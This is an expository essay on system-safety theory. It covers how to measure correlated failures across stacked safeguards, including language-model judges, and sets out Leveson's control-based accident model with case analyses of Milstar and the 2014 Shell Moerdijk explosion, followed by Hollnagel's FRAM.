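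To compare such stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would let through the same share of cases:

number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. If every layer misses 10%, a stack that misses 1% is worth two layers and one that misses 0.1% is worth three. By this measure, the three similar proofreaders are worth only 1.4 layers, while two of them with the fact-checker are worth about 3.5.

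Yang's two judges together are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and choosing judges from different developers gave no clear advantage. The rules combined with one judge are equivalent to about 2.1 layers, but that figure is uncertain because only seven cases got past both, and the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang found no sign that the rules' misses were related to the judge's, but a planned test failed to establish that they were independent.

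The measure can mislead when layers differ in quality. Suppose one layer misses 10% of cases and another misses half, including everything the first misses. The second layer adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.5, the lowest value possible for those miss rates. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to each result. The measure also doesn't show how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases count as two, though together they let a quarter through, while a single layer that misses 1% counts as one.

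### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two layers may miss the same case because it would be hard for any layer, or because they work the same way and share a blind spot. Suppose a school taught three proofreaders that "accomodate" is a correct spelling. All three would miss the error, but a reader from another school would notice it. Replacing one of the three with that reader would solve this problem, but it would not help them catch a wrong date that no reader could spot without looking it up.

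Joint failures alone do not show which explanation is right. Knight and Leveson assumed in their calculation that a program was equally likely to fail on every input. When they rejected independence, they may have detected only that some inputs are harder than others, which Eckhardt and Lee had shown is enough to make failures correlated. The students' answers fit this explanation, since they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Forty years later, the coding agents also had trouble with the geometry, which suggests that the problem itself is hard. But language models learn from what people have written, so they could also have picked up a human misconception.

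An analyst can try to allow for the difficulty of each case by looking at how the other layers did on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this with test questions, comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer to that question. However, the other layers may have the same blind spot. For example, if the remaining readers also learned the spelling "accomodate" at the same school, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the word is hard.

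Measuring difficulty with a different kind of layer has the opposite problem, because a case that is hard for a fixed rule may be easy for a language model. Across several versions of the calculation, Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which other checks were used to measure it and whether passing a case to a human counted as a miss. The remainder does not prove a shared mechanism, because it may reflect difficulty that the other checks failed to detect.

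A more direct test would vary where the errors come from. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes such a test for one model that writes software and another that reviews it, but reports no data. The reviewer would examine both the writer's faults and faults planted by someone else. If it missed more of the writer's faults, the two models might share a blind spot. But the planted faults might also be easier to find, so the experimenter would first have to match the two sets for difficulty, using reviewers unrelated to either model.

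## Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Leveson thinks that counts of failures, like those in the experiments on joint failure, leave out many modern accidents, because every part of a system can do what its designers asked and the system can still cause a loss. Leveson set out her alternative in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* in 2004. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, developed it at book length, and in 2026 Leveson restated it for chemical plants. The argument has five steps:

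1. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a system's parts in their interaction and to none of them alone.
2. Reliability is a different property, so a reliable part can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe.
3. Software does what its instructions specify, so many losses involve no failed component.
4. An investigator who describes a loss as a chain of events has to choose where the chain begins.
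5. Engineers should therefore enforce constraints on how the whole system behaves, and not only try to prevent failures.

### Reliable parts and safe parts

Leveson's usual example of emergence is a valve. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks by testing it on a bench, but she cannot call it safe until she knows which plant it will go into. Even a relief valve that always opens at the right pressure can scald people if it vents across a footpath instead of above an empty roof.

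Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while releasing toxic material every day. An operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable by this definition, but she may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong. Greater reliability can even make a system more dangerous. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

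The contrast between reliability and safety is less sharp than Leveson suggests. Reliability also depends on the surroundings, and she concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can change it. The difference is that a valve's maker can list the temperatures and pressures it will tolerate, but not everything that the other parts of an unknown plant might do. Inspecting parts is still useful even if safety is emergent, because a valve that sticks is a problem in almost any plant that relies on it.

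### Losses without a failed part

Leveson's main example of the third step is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air.

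The sensor, the valves and the program all worked as specified. More reliable ones would not have prevented the accident, and neither would a backup computer running the same program. However, the claim that nothing failed depends on a narrow definition of failure, in which a component fails only if it does not meet its requirements. Somebody wrote a bad requirement, and Reason would call that a latent condition. Leveson would agree that it was a design error, but she argues that engineers who look only for parts that might break will not find it.

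Extra parts can also introduce new errors. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could make up for faults in the other. Leveson reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. One aircraft cannot show how often safeguards introduce faults in this way.

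### Where a chain of events begins

Leveson's complaint that investigators choose where a chain of events begins is more persuasive in real cases than in the example of the corroded tank. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency. It left out an order from the operation's commander, who had exempted helicopters from that rule because of a different safety concern. Starting the chain one step earlier, with that order, would have shown that the helicopter pilots were obeying it rather than making a mistake.

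In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging control cables. The pilot managed to land. Several groups of investigators and engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and tried only to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974, the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

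Investigators can agree on two events but disagree about the link between them. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot asked to follow an approach named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link, from the pilot's haste to the lack of an international standard for naming beacons. All are plausible, and an investigator who picks one has no obvious reason to look for the others.

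### A control loop and the levels above it

A safety constraint is a rule about how a system may behave, for example that the solvent must never rise above the rim of its tank. In STAMP, a loss occurs when the parts of a system interact in a way that breaks such a rule. Someone or something has to enforce each constraint, and Leveson uses the control loop, a standard engineering idea, to describe how.

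In the simplest loop at the solvent tank, the operator is the controller and the filling of the tank is the controlled process. Stopping the pump is her control action, and the gauge reading is her feedback. Her process model consists of her beliefs about how full the tank is, how fast it is filling, and what will happen if she stops the pump. Software also has a process model, stored in its variables. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures.

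Leveson draws on the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby for the four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out the state of the process. On the day of the spill, the operator had the first two. Because she was on the phone and not watching the gauge, she had no up-to-date feedback, and in her model of the process there was still time to finish the call.

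The plant's manager in turn controls a process made up of the operator and her tank. His control actions include budgets, staffing and procedures, and his feedback comes from test results and incident reports. A regulator controls the company through rules and inspections, and a legislature controls the regulator. Leveson calls this arrangement a control structure. It resembles the levels in Rasmussen's AcciMap, but she adds a second hierarchy for the people who design and build the system. Designers have to tell operators how they assumed people would use the system, and operators have to tell designers when those assumptions no longer hold.

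Two controllers can each do their own job and still leave a necessary task undone. Leveson cites Jacques Leplat's research on the steel industry, where a signal that showed transport workers the state of a blast furnace broke down. The furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it, so nobody did. Leplat found that 67% of the technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where departments worked together, although these areas accounted for a small part of the plant's activity.

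### The Milstar satellite

In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson shows how much damage a wrong process model can do. On 30 April 1999, the US Air Force launched a Milstar communications satellite from Cape Canaveral on a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage. Somebody preparing the Centaur's flight data had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The number belonged to a filter meant to stop the vehicle from reacting to sloshing fuel. With the wrong value, the filter reduced every measurement of the vehicle's roll to about zero.

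The flight control software therefore had a process model in which the Centaur was not rolling. It sent commands suited to a steady vehicle, and the Centaur began to roll back and forth until its fuel sloshed and it tumbled. After the first of three engine burns, the small thrusters used almost 85% of their propellant to steady it. The Centaur released the satellite, which had cost about $800 million, into an orbit too low to be useful.

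Leveson writes that neither the filter nor the flight software failed, since both worked correctly with the data they had. This seems strained, because most engineers would call a mistyped number a fault. Her approach is more useful for understanding the checks that should have caught it:

- The supervisor did not check the typed value.
- The independent testers checked the number in the design, not the one on the tape that would fly.
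- The system test used simulated values.
- A week before launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed the odd roll data and phoned the designers, who put it down to an expected change in the file.
- On launch day, another engineer noticed it and ran a check on the gyroscopes. The check used default numbers and found nothing wrong.

Reason's picture could show these checks as slices with holes in the same place, but not why the holes matched. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, and Leveson adds that everyone assumed somebody else was doing so. The testers had a wrong model of one another's work as well as of the software. Each group's trust in the other checks weakened its own check, so the layers interacted.

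### STPA and CAST

STPA applies this account before a loss has happened. It has four steps:

1. The analyst agrees with the people affected on the losses to prevent, and on the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. She draws the control structure.
3. She takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard.
4. She works out scenarios in which a controller might act in that way.

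In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a control action can be unsafe. The drain in the concrete wall around the solvent tank illustrates all of them. Workers have to open it after heavy rain, or the space inside the wall fills with water.

| How the action is unsafe | Opening the drain |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Rainwater stays inside the wall and leaves less room for a spill |
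| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | A worker opens the drain while there is solvent inside the wall |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A worker opens the drain before checking that the liquid is only water |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A worker leaves the drain open after the water has gone |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why a worker would leave the drain open. She might expect the next shift to close it. Her instructions might cover when to open the drain but not when to close it, and the control room might have no light to show whether it is open. In these scenarios nothing breaks and nobody disobeys an instruction. The analyst might then recommend a drain that closes by itself when the worker lets go of the handle.

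CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is the matching method for investigating a loss. The analyst lists the events that led directly to the loss, then examines each controller in the structure to find out what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its decisions made sense at the time. Leveson has applied CAST to many losses, including the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk.

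### Whether "inadequate control" explains a loss

Leveson's vocabulary can make a plain fact sound like a discovery. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up, she writes, its O-rings "did not adequately control propellant gas release", which means that the seals leaked. An analyst can describe any loss this way, because after the event she can always write a constraint that the system broke. If a meteorite came through the roof of the solvent tank, an analyst using STAMP would class it as an external disturbance that the system did not adequately control. No accident could therefore count against the theory, and Hollnagel, Reason and Paries admitted that the same is true of the Swiss cheese model.

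Leveson goes beyond the phrase "inadequate control" to ask why NASA chose that design for the joint, why nobody found the flaw during development, and what happened to the data on damaged seals from earlier flights and the engineers' worries about cold weather. The phrase prompts these questions, and the answers explain the loss.

A prompt is most valuable before an accident, when nobody knows which constraint will matter. Writing the right constraint is hard even afterwards. For the English reactor, Leveson proposes that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software should always open the water valve first. But on the day of the accident some water was flowing, though not enough, so the plant may have satisfied her constraint as worded. A better constraint would have specified how much water was needed, or required the computer to keep increasing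 the flow after an alarm. Only tests against other methods can show whether analysts who use STPA find more of these problems in advance.

### Whether control structures need a stopping rule

Analysts choose where the top of a control structure is, just as they choose where a chain of events starts. Leveson's general diagram has Congress and the state legislatures at the top, but an analyst could go on to ask why voters elected people who cut the regulator's funds. In her Milstar analysis, she often has to stop because the accident report contains no more information. Lack of information is also one of the reasons she gives for arbitrary stopping points in event chains.

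Leveson's method still has a better stopping rule than the one she criticises. The analyst first draws a diagram of everyone responsible for enforcing the constraint, and then has to examine all of them. An investigator who used this method on the Windsor incident would have had to examine the door's designers and the aviation regulator as well as the baggage handler.

A drawback of this approach is that it produces long lists of factors. The investigation of the helicopter shootdown identified 130. Leveson declines to rank causes by importance, and agrees with the injury researcher William Haddon that engineers should look for factors that they can control, that are easy to change, and whose change would prevent large classes of accidents. This is close to Hopkins's rule of keeping only the causes that somebody could control. It also resembles a habit that Leveson criticises, in which investigators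 stop at the first event they know how to fix, but her investigators are supposed to look at everything before they choose.

### How far Leveson differs from Reason

Hopkins thinks that Leveson's approach is very similar to Reason's, despite her attacks on him. He has a good case for accidents with roots in an organisation. Leveson now sorts causes into three levels. The lowest contains the events, the next contains conditions such as a badly designed valve or an operator who did not notice something, and the highest contains systemic factors such as production pressure, complacency and poor maintenance procedures. Reason's more elaborate 1997 drawing also has organisational conditions behind workplace conditions and unsafe acts. Leveson and Reason both treat an operator's error as something to explain, and would look beyond the operator's lapse to explain the solvent spill.

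The two accounts differ more over the reactor. Reason could call the instruction to leave all controls alone a latent condition, but his Swiss cheese model gives an analyst no procedure for finding it before the accident. An analyst using STPA would have to ask when leaving the cooling water alone could be dangerous, which a chemist could have answered. Reason's model also has no counterpart to Leveson's process model, so it does not prompt an analyst to ask what the Milstar testers believed about one another's tests. Hopkins is therefore right that the two accounts recognise similar kinds of causes, but they differ in how an analyst would search for them.

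Leveson's wording has become more conciliatory. In 2011, she listed seven old assumptions about safety next to the new ones she wanted engineers to adopt. In her 2026 paper, she keeps the old assumptions about causes and adds to them. She still calls STAMP a paradigm change, but if it covers chains of failures among other things, an engineer can adopt it without giving up layers, alarms or backup pumps.

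### Risk without a probability

Leveson departs more clearly from standard engineering in her definition of risk. Engineers usually define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas she defines it by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints". In 2011, she had said only that there may be better ways than probability to understand and communicate risk.

Leveson's best argument for a change comes from an explosion in an Air Force system with two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second if the first did not open. One day he pressed the button for the first valve, and the indicator lights showed that it had opened. But an engineer had wired the lights to show only that the valve had power. The operator left the second valve shut, and the system exploded. Before the accident, analysts had correctly calculated that both valves were unlikely to fail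 at once, but their calculation did not include the wiring. Leveson adds that if they had noticed the wiring error, they should have corrected it instead of estimating its probability.

That is good advice when a correction is cheap. But suppose the manager of the solvent plant can afford a higher wall or a second alarm, but not both. Either would make the controls more powerful, and Leveson's definition provides no unit for comparing them. It also gives a regulator no limit to set, such as one failure in a billion hours, and no way to tell when a plant has enough safeguards. Haddon's advice to look for changes that prevent large classes of accidents requires some estimate of how many accidents each change would prevent.

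A probability is also easier to prove wrong. If an analyst predicts one spill every 100,000 years and two happen in a decade, she has almost certainly made a mistake. There is no similar way to check a claim that the controls are powerful. As a partial substitute, Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a design. For example, the designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay still while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children. A manufacturer that tracked patients' ages would have known that the risk had changed, though not by how much.

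Most of Leveson's objections are to particular calculations rather than to probability itself. She objects when analysts multiply probabilities as if failures were independent, leave out design errors, or invent numbers for software and management. She and Knight measured joint failures directly in an experiment, and her method can be used alongside such measurements. An analyst using STPA on the solvent tank would ask how the operator's process model could be wrong, and might discover the problem with foam. To decide whether the plant needs a higher wall, the analyst would still have to find out how often the solvent foams.

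## The 2014 Shell Moerdijk explosion under the three kinds of model

On the evening of 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson uses the accident to argue that a plant can blow up even though its protection devices work as designed. The facts come from *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the official report of the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid). Leveson reanalysed them in 2016 and 2017 in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, for a comparison of accident analysis methods by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. She returned to the case in her 2026 paper. She worked from the Board's report, so her analyses interpret its findings but cannot confirm them.

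### The evening of the explosion

The reactors contained pellets of catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Shell had shut the plant down on 25 May to replace the pellets. Before production could resume, the operators had to warm two reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that was also the plant's raw material. The ethylbenzene trickled down over the pellets, and a flow of nitrogen helped spread it evenly.

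Each reactor emptied into a vessel that separated liquid from gas. Gas from the second vessel went to a flare, a burner that disposes of surplus gas. Flammable liquid must not reach the flare, so an automatic protection system closed the route when the liquid in that vessel rose too high.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The operator starts to circulate ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | The operator starts to heat it, and the flow to the second reactor soon becomes unstable |
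| 21:28 | The operator adds more heat because the temperature is rising too slowly |
| 22:16 | The liquid level gets too high, and the protection system closes the route to the flare |
| 22:45 | The pressure has risen slowly to 7.8 bar |
| 22:48:03 | An alarm reports a pressure of 12 bar |
| 22:48:26 | The second reactor explodes, and a separation vessel explodes about 20 seconds later |

Some of the pellets had stayed dry because the nitrogen flow was too low and the ethylbenzene flow to the second reactor had twice fallen almost to zero. According to Shell's later laboratory work, ethylbenzene starts to react with a chromium compound in the pellets at about 90°C and gives off heat. The liquid carried this heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry patches kept getting hotter. At around 180°C, ethylbenzene also reacts with the copper oxide in the pellets and releases gas. The reactions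 then reinforced each other until nobody could stop them, which chemists call a runaway. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot patches.

The gas could not reach the flare. The liquid level dropped again soon after 22:16, but the route stayed closed. The operator had reopened it after an earlier closure that evening but did not this time. In the last two minutes, the pressure rose from about 7 bar to beyond the reactor's limit of at least 93 bar. The relief valves on the separation vessels were not designed for such a fast rise.

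The explosion threw parts of the reactor 250 metres. The pressure wave and burning pellets injured two contractors working nearby. In 2019, a court fined Shell €2.5 million for failing to prevent the explosion and for breaching emissions limits (Meijer, 2019, *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*).

### Three explanations from the same facts

An analyst can describe the accident as a chain of events, as latent conditions and holes in the defences, or as inadequate control, without disputing any of the Board's findings.

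| | Chain of events | Latent conditions and holes | Inadequate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it brings out | The physical sequence, and the points where somebody could have interrupted it | Weaknesses that had existed for years, and the mistaken belief behind many of them | What operators and managers believed, and the conflict between keeping liquid in and letting gas out |
| What it omits | Why Shell expected no reaction, and why the operators carried on | How one safeguard, by working, could disable another | How likely each scenario was, and which change to pay for first |
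| What people would change | Nitrogen flow, heating rate, sensors and relief valves | Test every new catalyst, check work instructions against the design, and learn from incidents elsewhere | Redesign the gas outlet and the control system for restarts, train operators for them, and watch for changes that undermine the design's assumptions |

### As a chain of events

The Board attributes the explosion to a series of events, beginning with dry pellets and ending with the reactor bursting. Leveson's list has nine entries, from the shutdown to the emergency response. Most of the steps before the explosion suggest a practical remedy, such as more nitrogen or more sensors. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from the Dutch engineers' society, notes that the start-up procedures have since changed.

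The events do not form a single line, however. In Leveson's list, the protection system closes the route to the flare straight after the reactions produce gas, which makes it look as if the gas triggered the closure. According to the Board, the liquid level rose because the operator was adjusting the unstable flow of ethylbenzene by hand. The same unstable flow had left pellets dry, so it both helped to start the reaction and led to the closure that trapped the gas. A numbered list does not show this, but a diagram with branches could.

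A chain can also lead investigators to the wrong remedy if they choose the wrong first event. In April 2010, operators at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, were warming a similar unit with the same type of catalyst when a runaway reaction raised the temperature to 685°C. The reactor did not explode. The central pump had failed, which cut off the ethylbenzene, and the route to the flare, which had also closed there, reopened in time. The operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and mainly recommended modifying the hydrogen system. If the operators were right, Shell fixed the wrong thing and kept believing that ethylbenzene was safe.

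### As latent conditions and holes

That belief came from a test Shell ran in 1977, 37 years before the explosion. Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. It never repeated the test with later catalysts, although almost everything about the process changed. Shell had done the test for a reactor full of liquid, in which the pellets are always wet, but later chose the trickling design for Moerdijk's second plant. It also approved a catalyst from a new supplier around 2000.

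In 2011, the supplier changed its manufacturing process, and the share of hexavalent chromium compounds in the pellets rose from at most 0.2% to as much as 5%. The new pellets still met the agreed specification. The supplier listed the change on the safety sheet that came with them, but nobody at Shell noticed. When Shell screened the pellets for risks in 2014, it assumed they had the same properties as the old ones. The Board concluded that a basic test would have revealed the danger.

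Other layers had holes too. The design data called for heating at 30°C per hour, but the work instructions left this out, and the operators and a process engineer settled on 50°C per hour. The instructions also left out the nitrogen flow, which the designers had specified as 475 kilograms per hour. The actual flow was about 240. Shell later calculated that the pellets had needed about 1,700, so an operator who followed the design exactly would probably still have left some of them dry.

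The operator and the team leader knew the unit well in normal production, but neither had restarted it after a catalyst change, which happens only once every three or four years. In Reason's terms, adding heat and leaving the gas outlet closed were active failures. The Board thought the operators were wrong to let the process continue, but it also held Shell responsible for putting them in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions.

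This explanation shows how the conditions for the accident developed over decades. It accounts less well for the protection system that closed the route to the flare. A slice with a hole represents a safeguard that lets its hazard through, but this system had worked as a safeguard by keeping the liquid out of the flare.

### As inadequate control

An analyst who treats the explosion as a failure of control asks what each controller knew and believed. Engineers had set up the automatic control system for normal production, so the operators had to manage the restart largely by hand. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. Alarms had sounded throughout the shift, and the operators expected unstable levels and flows during a restart, so they had little reason to think anything unusual was happening.

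The managers also had poor feedback. They judged the plant's safety mainly by the number of leaks, which had fallen sharply. Operators wrote the work instructions for each restart, basing the 2014 version on the 2011 one, which was based on one from 2007. They did not use the design book because they found it too hard to understand. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper, and they thought well of the company.

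Leveson also asks whether anybody had noticed the conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it. She says this "seems like a predictable design flaw". An analyst using STPA would have had to ask when closing the route to the flare could be dangerous, and one answer is when the reactor is producing gas. That answer is easy to give after the explosion, but an analyst could have asked the question without knowing about the reaction with the catalyst.

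Leveson's analysis also has gaps. She had to guess how Shell divided responsibility for safety, and she left the physical repairs to a chemical engineer. A plant manager would learn from the analysis that the pressure relief was inadequate, but not how large the valves should be.

The summary that Leveson's team wrote for the Joint Research Centre (2018) shows how much a method affects what analysts look for. One member used Storybuilder, which sorts an accident into failed barriers and the management failures behind them, and reported no serious gaps in the information. Leveson used CAST and found several dozen unanswered questions. Two of her colleagues still wanted proof of her claim that CAST generally produces more useful information than other methods.

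### Whether the protection devices failed

Leveson writes that the safety features at Moerdijk "worked as designed" until the reactor and the separation vessel gave way. This fairly describes the level protection, which was designed to keep liquid out of the flare and closed the route at 22:16 when the level got too high. The relief valves also had the capacity their designers intended, but it was too small for a runaway reaction.

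It is less clear that everything else worked. In her earlier analysis, Leveson wrote that not all the safety equipment had "worked as expected". She reported that the control system had carried out a reset after the first closure that evening but not after the second, and that the Board could not explain why. In 2026 she listed the missing reset among the things the system did not provide. In its main account, however, the Board says that the operator had to reopen the route by hand. If the reset should have been automatic, part of the control system may have malfunctioned. Leveson's claim is therefore better supported for the level protection and the relief valves than for the whole plant.

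Suppose an engineer had estimated before the restart that the level protection fails to close one time in 1,000 and that a relief valve sticks one time in 100. If these failures are independent, they happen together one time in 100,000. This estimate could be accurate and still have no bearing on the explosion, because neither failure happened. Measuring how often the two devices fail together, instead of assuming independence, would not have helped. Making the level protection more reliable would only have made it more certain to trap the gas.

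Defenders of layered models can reasonably reply that a relief valve too small for a runaway reaction is a latent condition, and that a layer has failed if it does not stop its hazard, whether or not anything in it broke. In that sense, the relief valves and the gas outlet both failed. Layer of protection analysis would have given the valves no credit against a runaway. But the analyst has to think of a runaway first, and Shell's designers had ruled one out.

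### What the reply costs

The reply works well for the size of the relief valves. An engineer can calculate how fast a valve can release gas and compare that with the fastest pressure rise she thinks possible. If she does this for a runaway reaction, she will find the hole in this defence without studying any other safeguard.

The reply is more costly for the gas outlet, which had nothing wrong with it when it was open. Whether it could release the gas depended on what the level protection was doing. Let f be the outlet's miss rate while it is open, and c the share of dangerous pressure rises that happen while the level protection has it closed. Then

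miss rate of the outlet = c + (1 − c) × f

Suppose f is 1%. In steady production the liquid seldom rises too high, so c might be 0.1%, which gives a miss rate of about 1.1%. During a restart the level swings, and c might be 30%, which raises the miss rate to about 31% with the same pipe and valve. If a manager made the level protection close earlier, to keep liquid out of the flare more reliably, c would rise, and so would the outlet's miss rate, even though nobody had changed the outlet itself.

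The relief valves have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their capacity does not change, but they have more gas to release when the outlet is closed, so a valve that is large enough for a moderate reaction with the outlet open might be too small with it closed.

An analyst can still write down a failure rate for each layer and use the general rule for joint probabilities, if she knows the state of the other safeguards. But the rate for a layer also depends on the phase of operation and on how another safeguard is set. The defender can therefore keep the picture of slices and holes, but has to give up the idea that an inspector can measure each slice separately.

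### Interaction and correlated failure

Moerdijk had both correlated failures and an interaction between safeguards. The correlated failures had a common cause, Shell's belief that ethylbenzene was harmless. It led analysts to leave the warming phase out of their safety studies and operators to treat that phase as routine. The belief would have weakened both safeguards even if the analysts and operators had never had any contact. The interaction occurred because the level protection acted directly on the gas outlet.

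One way to tell the difference is to change only one safeguard and see whether the other handles the same case differently. If the three proofreaders work on separate copies of the encyclopedia and the publisher sends the first one home, the second still misses the same misprints, however strongly their mistakes are correlated. But if an engineer at Moerdijk had switched off the level protection, the outlet would have stayed open and gas could have left through it, possibly with some liquid.

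The difference affects how engineers should test safeguards. Knight and Leveson could measure correlated failures by testing each program separately. Testing the level protection and the gas outlet separately would have revealed no fault, because the level protection closes when it should and the gas outlet works when it is open. To find the interaction, an engineer would have to test them together, with a high liquid level and gas that needs to escape.

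The level protection and the outlet prevent different harms, so the plant needs both to succeed, whereas only one of two proofreaders has to catch a misprint. Counting joint failures can hide this difference and even make the interaction look like an advantage. When the liquid is high and gas has to escape, the level protection may close the route and trap the gas, or it may fail to close and let liquid through. At least one of the two safeguards works each time, so an engineer might never see both fail together.

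The remedies differ as well. Engineers often deal with common causes by using different kinds of equipment, but a level protection system from another manufacturer would have closed the same pipe. Making the pipe reopen automatically once the liquid level fell would have been more useful, since the level fell soon after 22:16. This might not have saved the reactor, because most of the pressure built up in the last two minutes, perhaps faster than an open outlet could have released it.

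But the closed outlet may have done damage earlier. At some point the pressure in the reactor rose above that of the incoming nitrogen, and the nitrogen stopped flowing. Since the nitrogen helped spread the ethylbenzene, more pellets probably dried out, which would have produced more heat, more gas and still higher pressure. The operator did not notice that the flow had stopped. Shell had not considered the nitrogen flow critical to safety, so an inspector checking the plant's safeguards one by one would have had no reason to look at it.

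## Hollnagel's functional resonance model

Operators often have to adjust a plant by hand to get it running, as the operator at Moerdijk did. On the evening of the explosion, those adjustments also helped to trap the gas. Erik Hollnagel bases his account of accidents on such adjustments. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018), his handbook for users of FRAM, argues that things go well and go wrong in much the same way.

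Hollnagel starts from the approximate adjustments people make because work never quite matches the plan. He calls the resulting differences from one occasion to the next performance variability. He thinks that it is rarely large enough in any one task to count as a failure, but that variations in several tasks occasionally combine badly. An accident may therefore happen without a broken part or a serious mistake. *Where the rubber meets the road*, a paper about putting clinical guidelines into practice, adds that people see an adjustment as "correct" or as an "error" only in hindsight.

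A manager who removes the habit behind an accident may also remove something that makes the work go well on other days. If the solvent plant banned phone calls while the tank fills, tanker drivers would not know when to unload and would queue at the gate.

Leveson objects that different outcomes must have different explanations. In her example, a car stops because its brakes perform as designed and fails to stop when they do not. She is right about any particular case, but Hollnagel could reply that the difference often lies in how adjustments combine rather than in the kind of adjustment. Even so, his name for the principle, "equivalence", is too strong. An operator may take calls during a hundred fills without a spill, even if the calls made a spill more likely each time. The principle also does little to explain brake failures. Hollnagel's handbook allows for worn parts and poor maintenance,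 but an analyst hardly needs a theory of everyday adjustments to explain why a car failed to stop after its brake fluid leaked out.

### Resonance as an analogy

A child on a swing goes higher if each small push comes at the right moment. Physicists call this resonance. In a related effect, stochastic resonance, random noise makes a weak signal detectable. Suppose a buzzer sounds when a voltage reaches 10, but the signal rises and falls without ever exceeding 8. Adding random fluctuations of up to 3 makes the buzzer sound sometimes, but only near the signal's peaks, so a listener can pick out the signal's rhythm.

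Hollnagel keeps the idea that variations too small to notice can combine into a noticeable one. He replaces the random noise with people's adjustments, which he thinks follow a few recognisable shortcuts, and calls the result functional resonance. An analyst can ask staff about their shortcuts before an accident, which she could not do with random noise.

Resonance in FRAM is what Hollnagel calls an "analogy", not a mechanism. A FRAM analyst cannot calculate a resonant frequency, as an engineer can for a footbridge that might sway dangerously, and has no equation that links the small variations to the large one. Hollnagel describes human work as varying with high frequency and organisations with low frequency, both with large amplitude, but by this he means how quickly and how much they change. Two tasks can combine without varying at matching frequencies.

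*The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a page on the method's website, uses the resonance analogy to stress that the effect is dynamic and "not attributable to a simple combination of causal links". An analogy cannot establish that, since small variations can also produce a large effect by simple addition, as when ten small delays make somebody miss a train. To show that anything like resonance has occurred, an analyst has to find one variation that makes another larger.

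Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, compare the metaphors behind the domino, Swiss cheese and FRAM models. They find resonance a very appropriate metaphor for accidents in organisations, but think FRAM's diagrams may not help people see how an accident develops.

### Functions, aspects and couplings

A FRAM analyst first lists the functions that make up an activity. A function is something that a person, an organisation or a machine has to do to produce a result, such as "to boil water" in Hollnagel's teaching example of making a cup of instant noodles. The analyst then describes each function using up to six aspects.

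| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Boiling water covers the noodles, so the waiting starts |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The lid is half open before anyone pours |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A clock for the waiting |
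| Control | What guides or regulates it | The filling instructions |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Two to three minutes of waiting |

Anything listed under the five aspects of a main function other than its output must be the output of another function. For example, the analyst adds the function "to read the instructions", whose output is the waiting time. Following this rule leads her to include things that everybody takes for granted. She stops at background functions, whose output she assumes will stay constant during the activity.

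Two functions are coupled when the output of one is the input, precondition, resource, control or time of the other. These couplings are only potential until the analyst applies the model to a particular occasion. Some of them then become active, and the functions take on an order.

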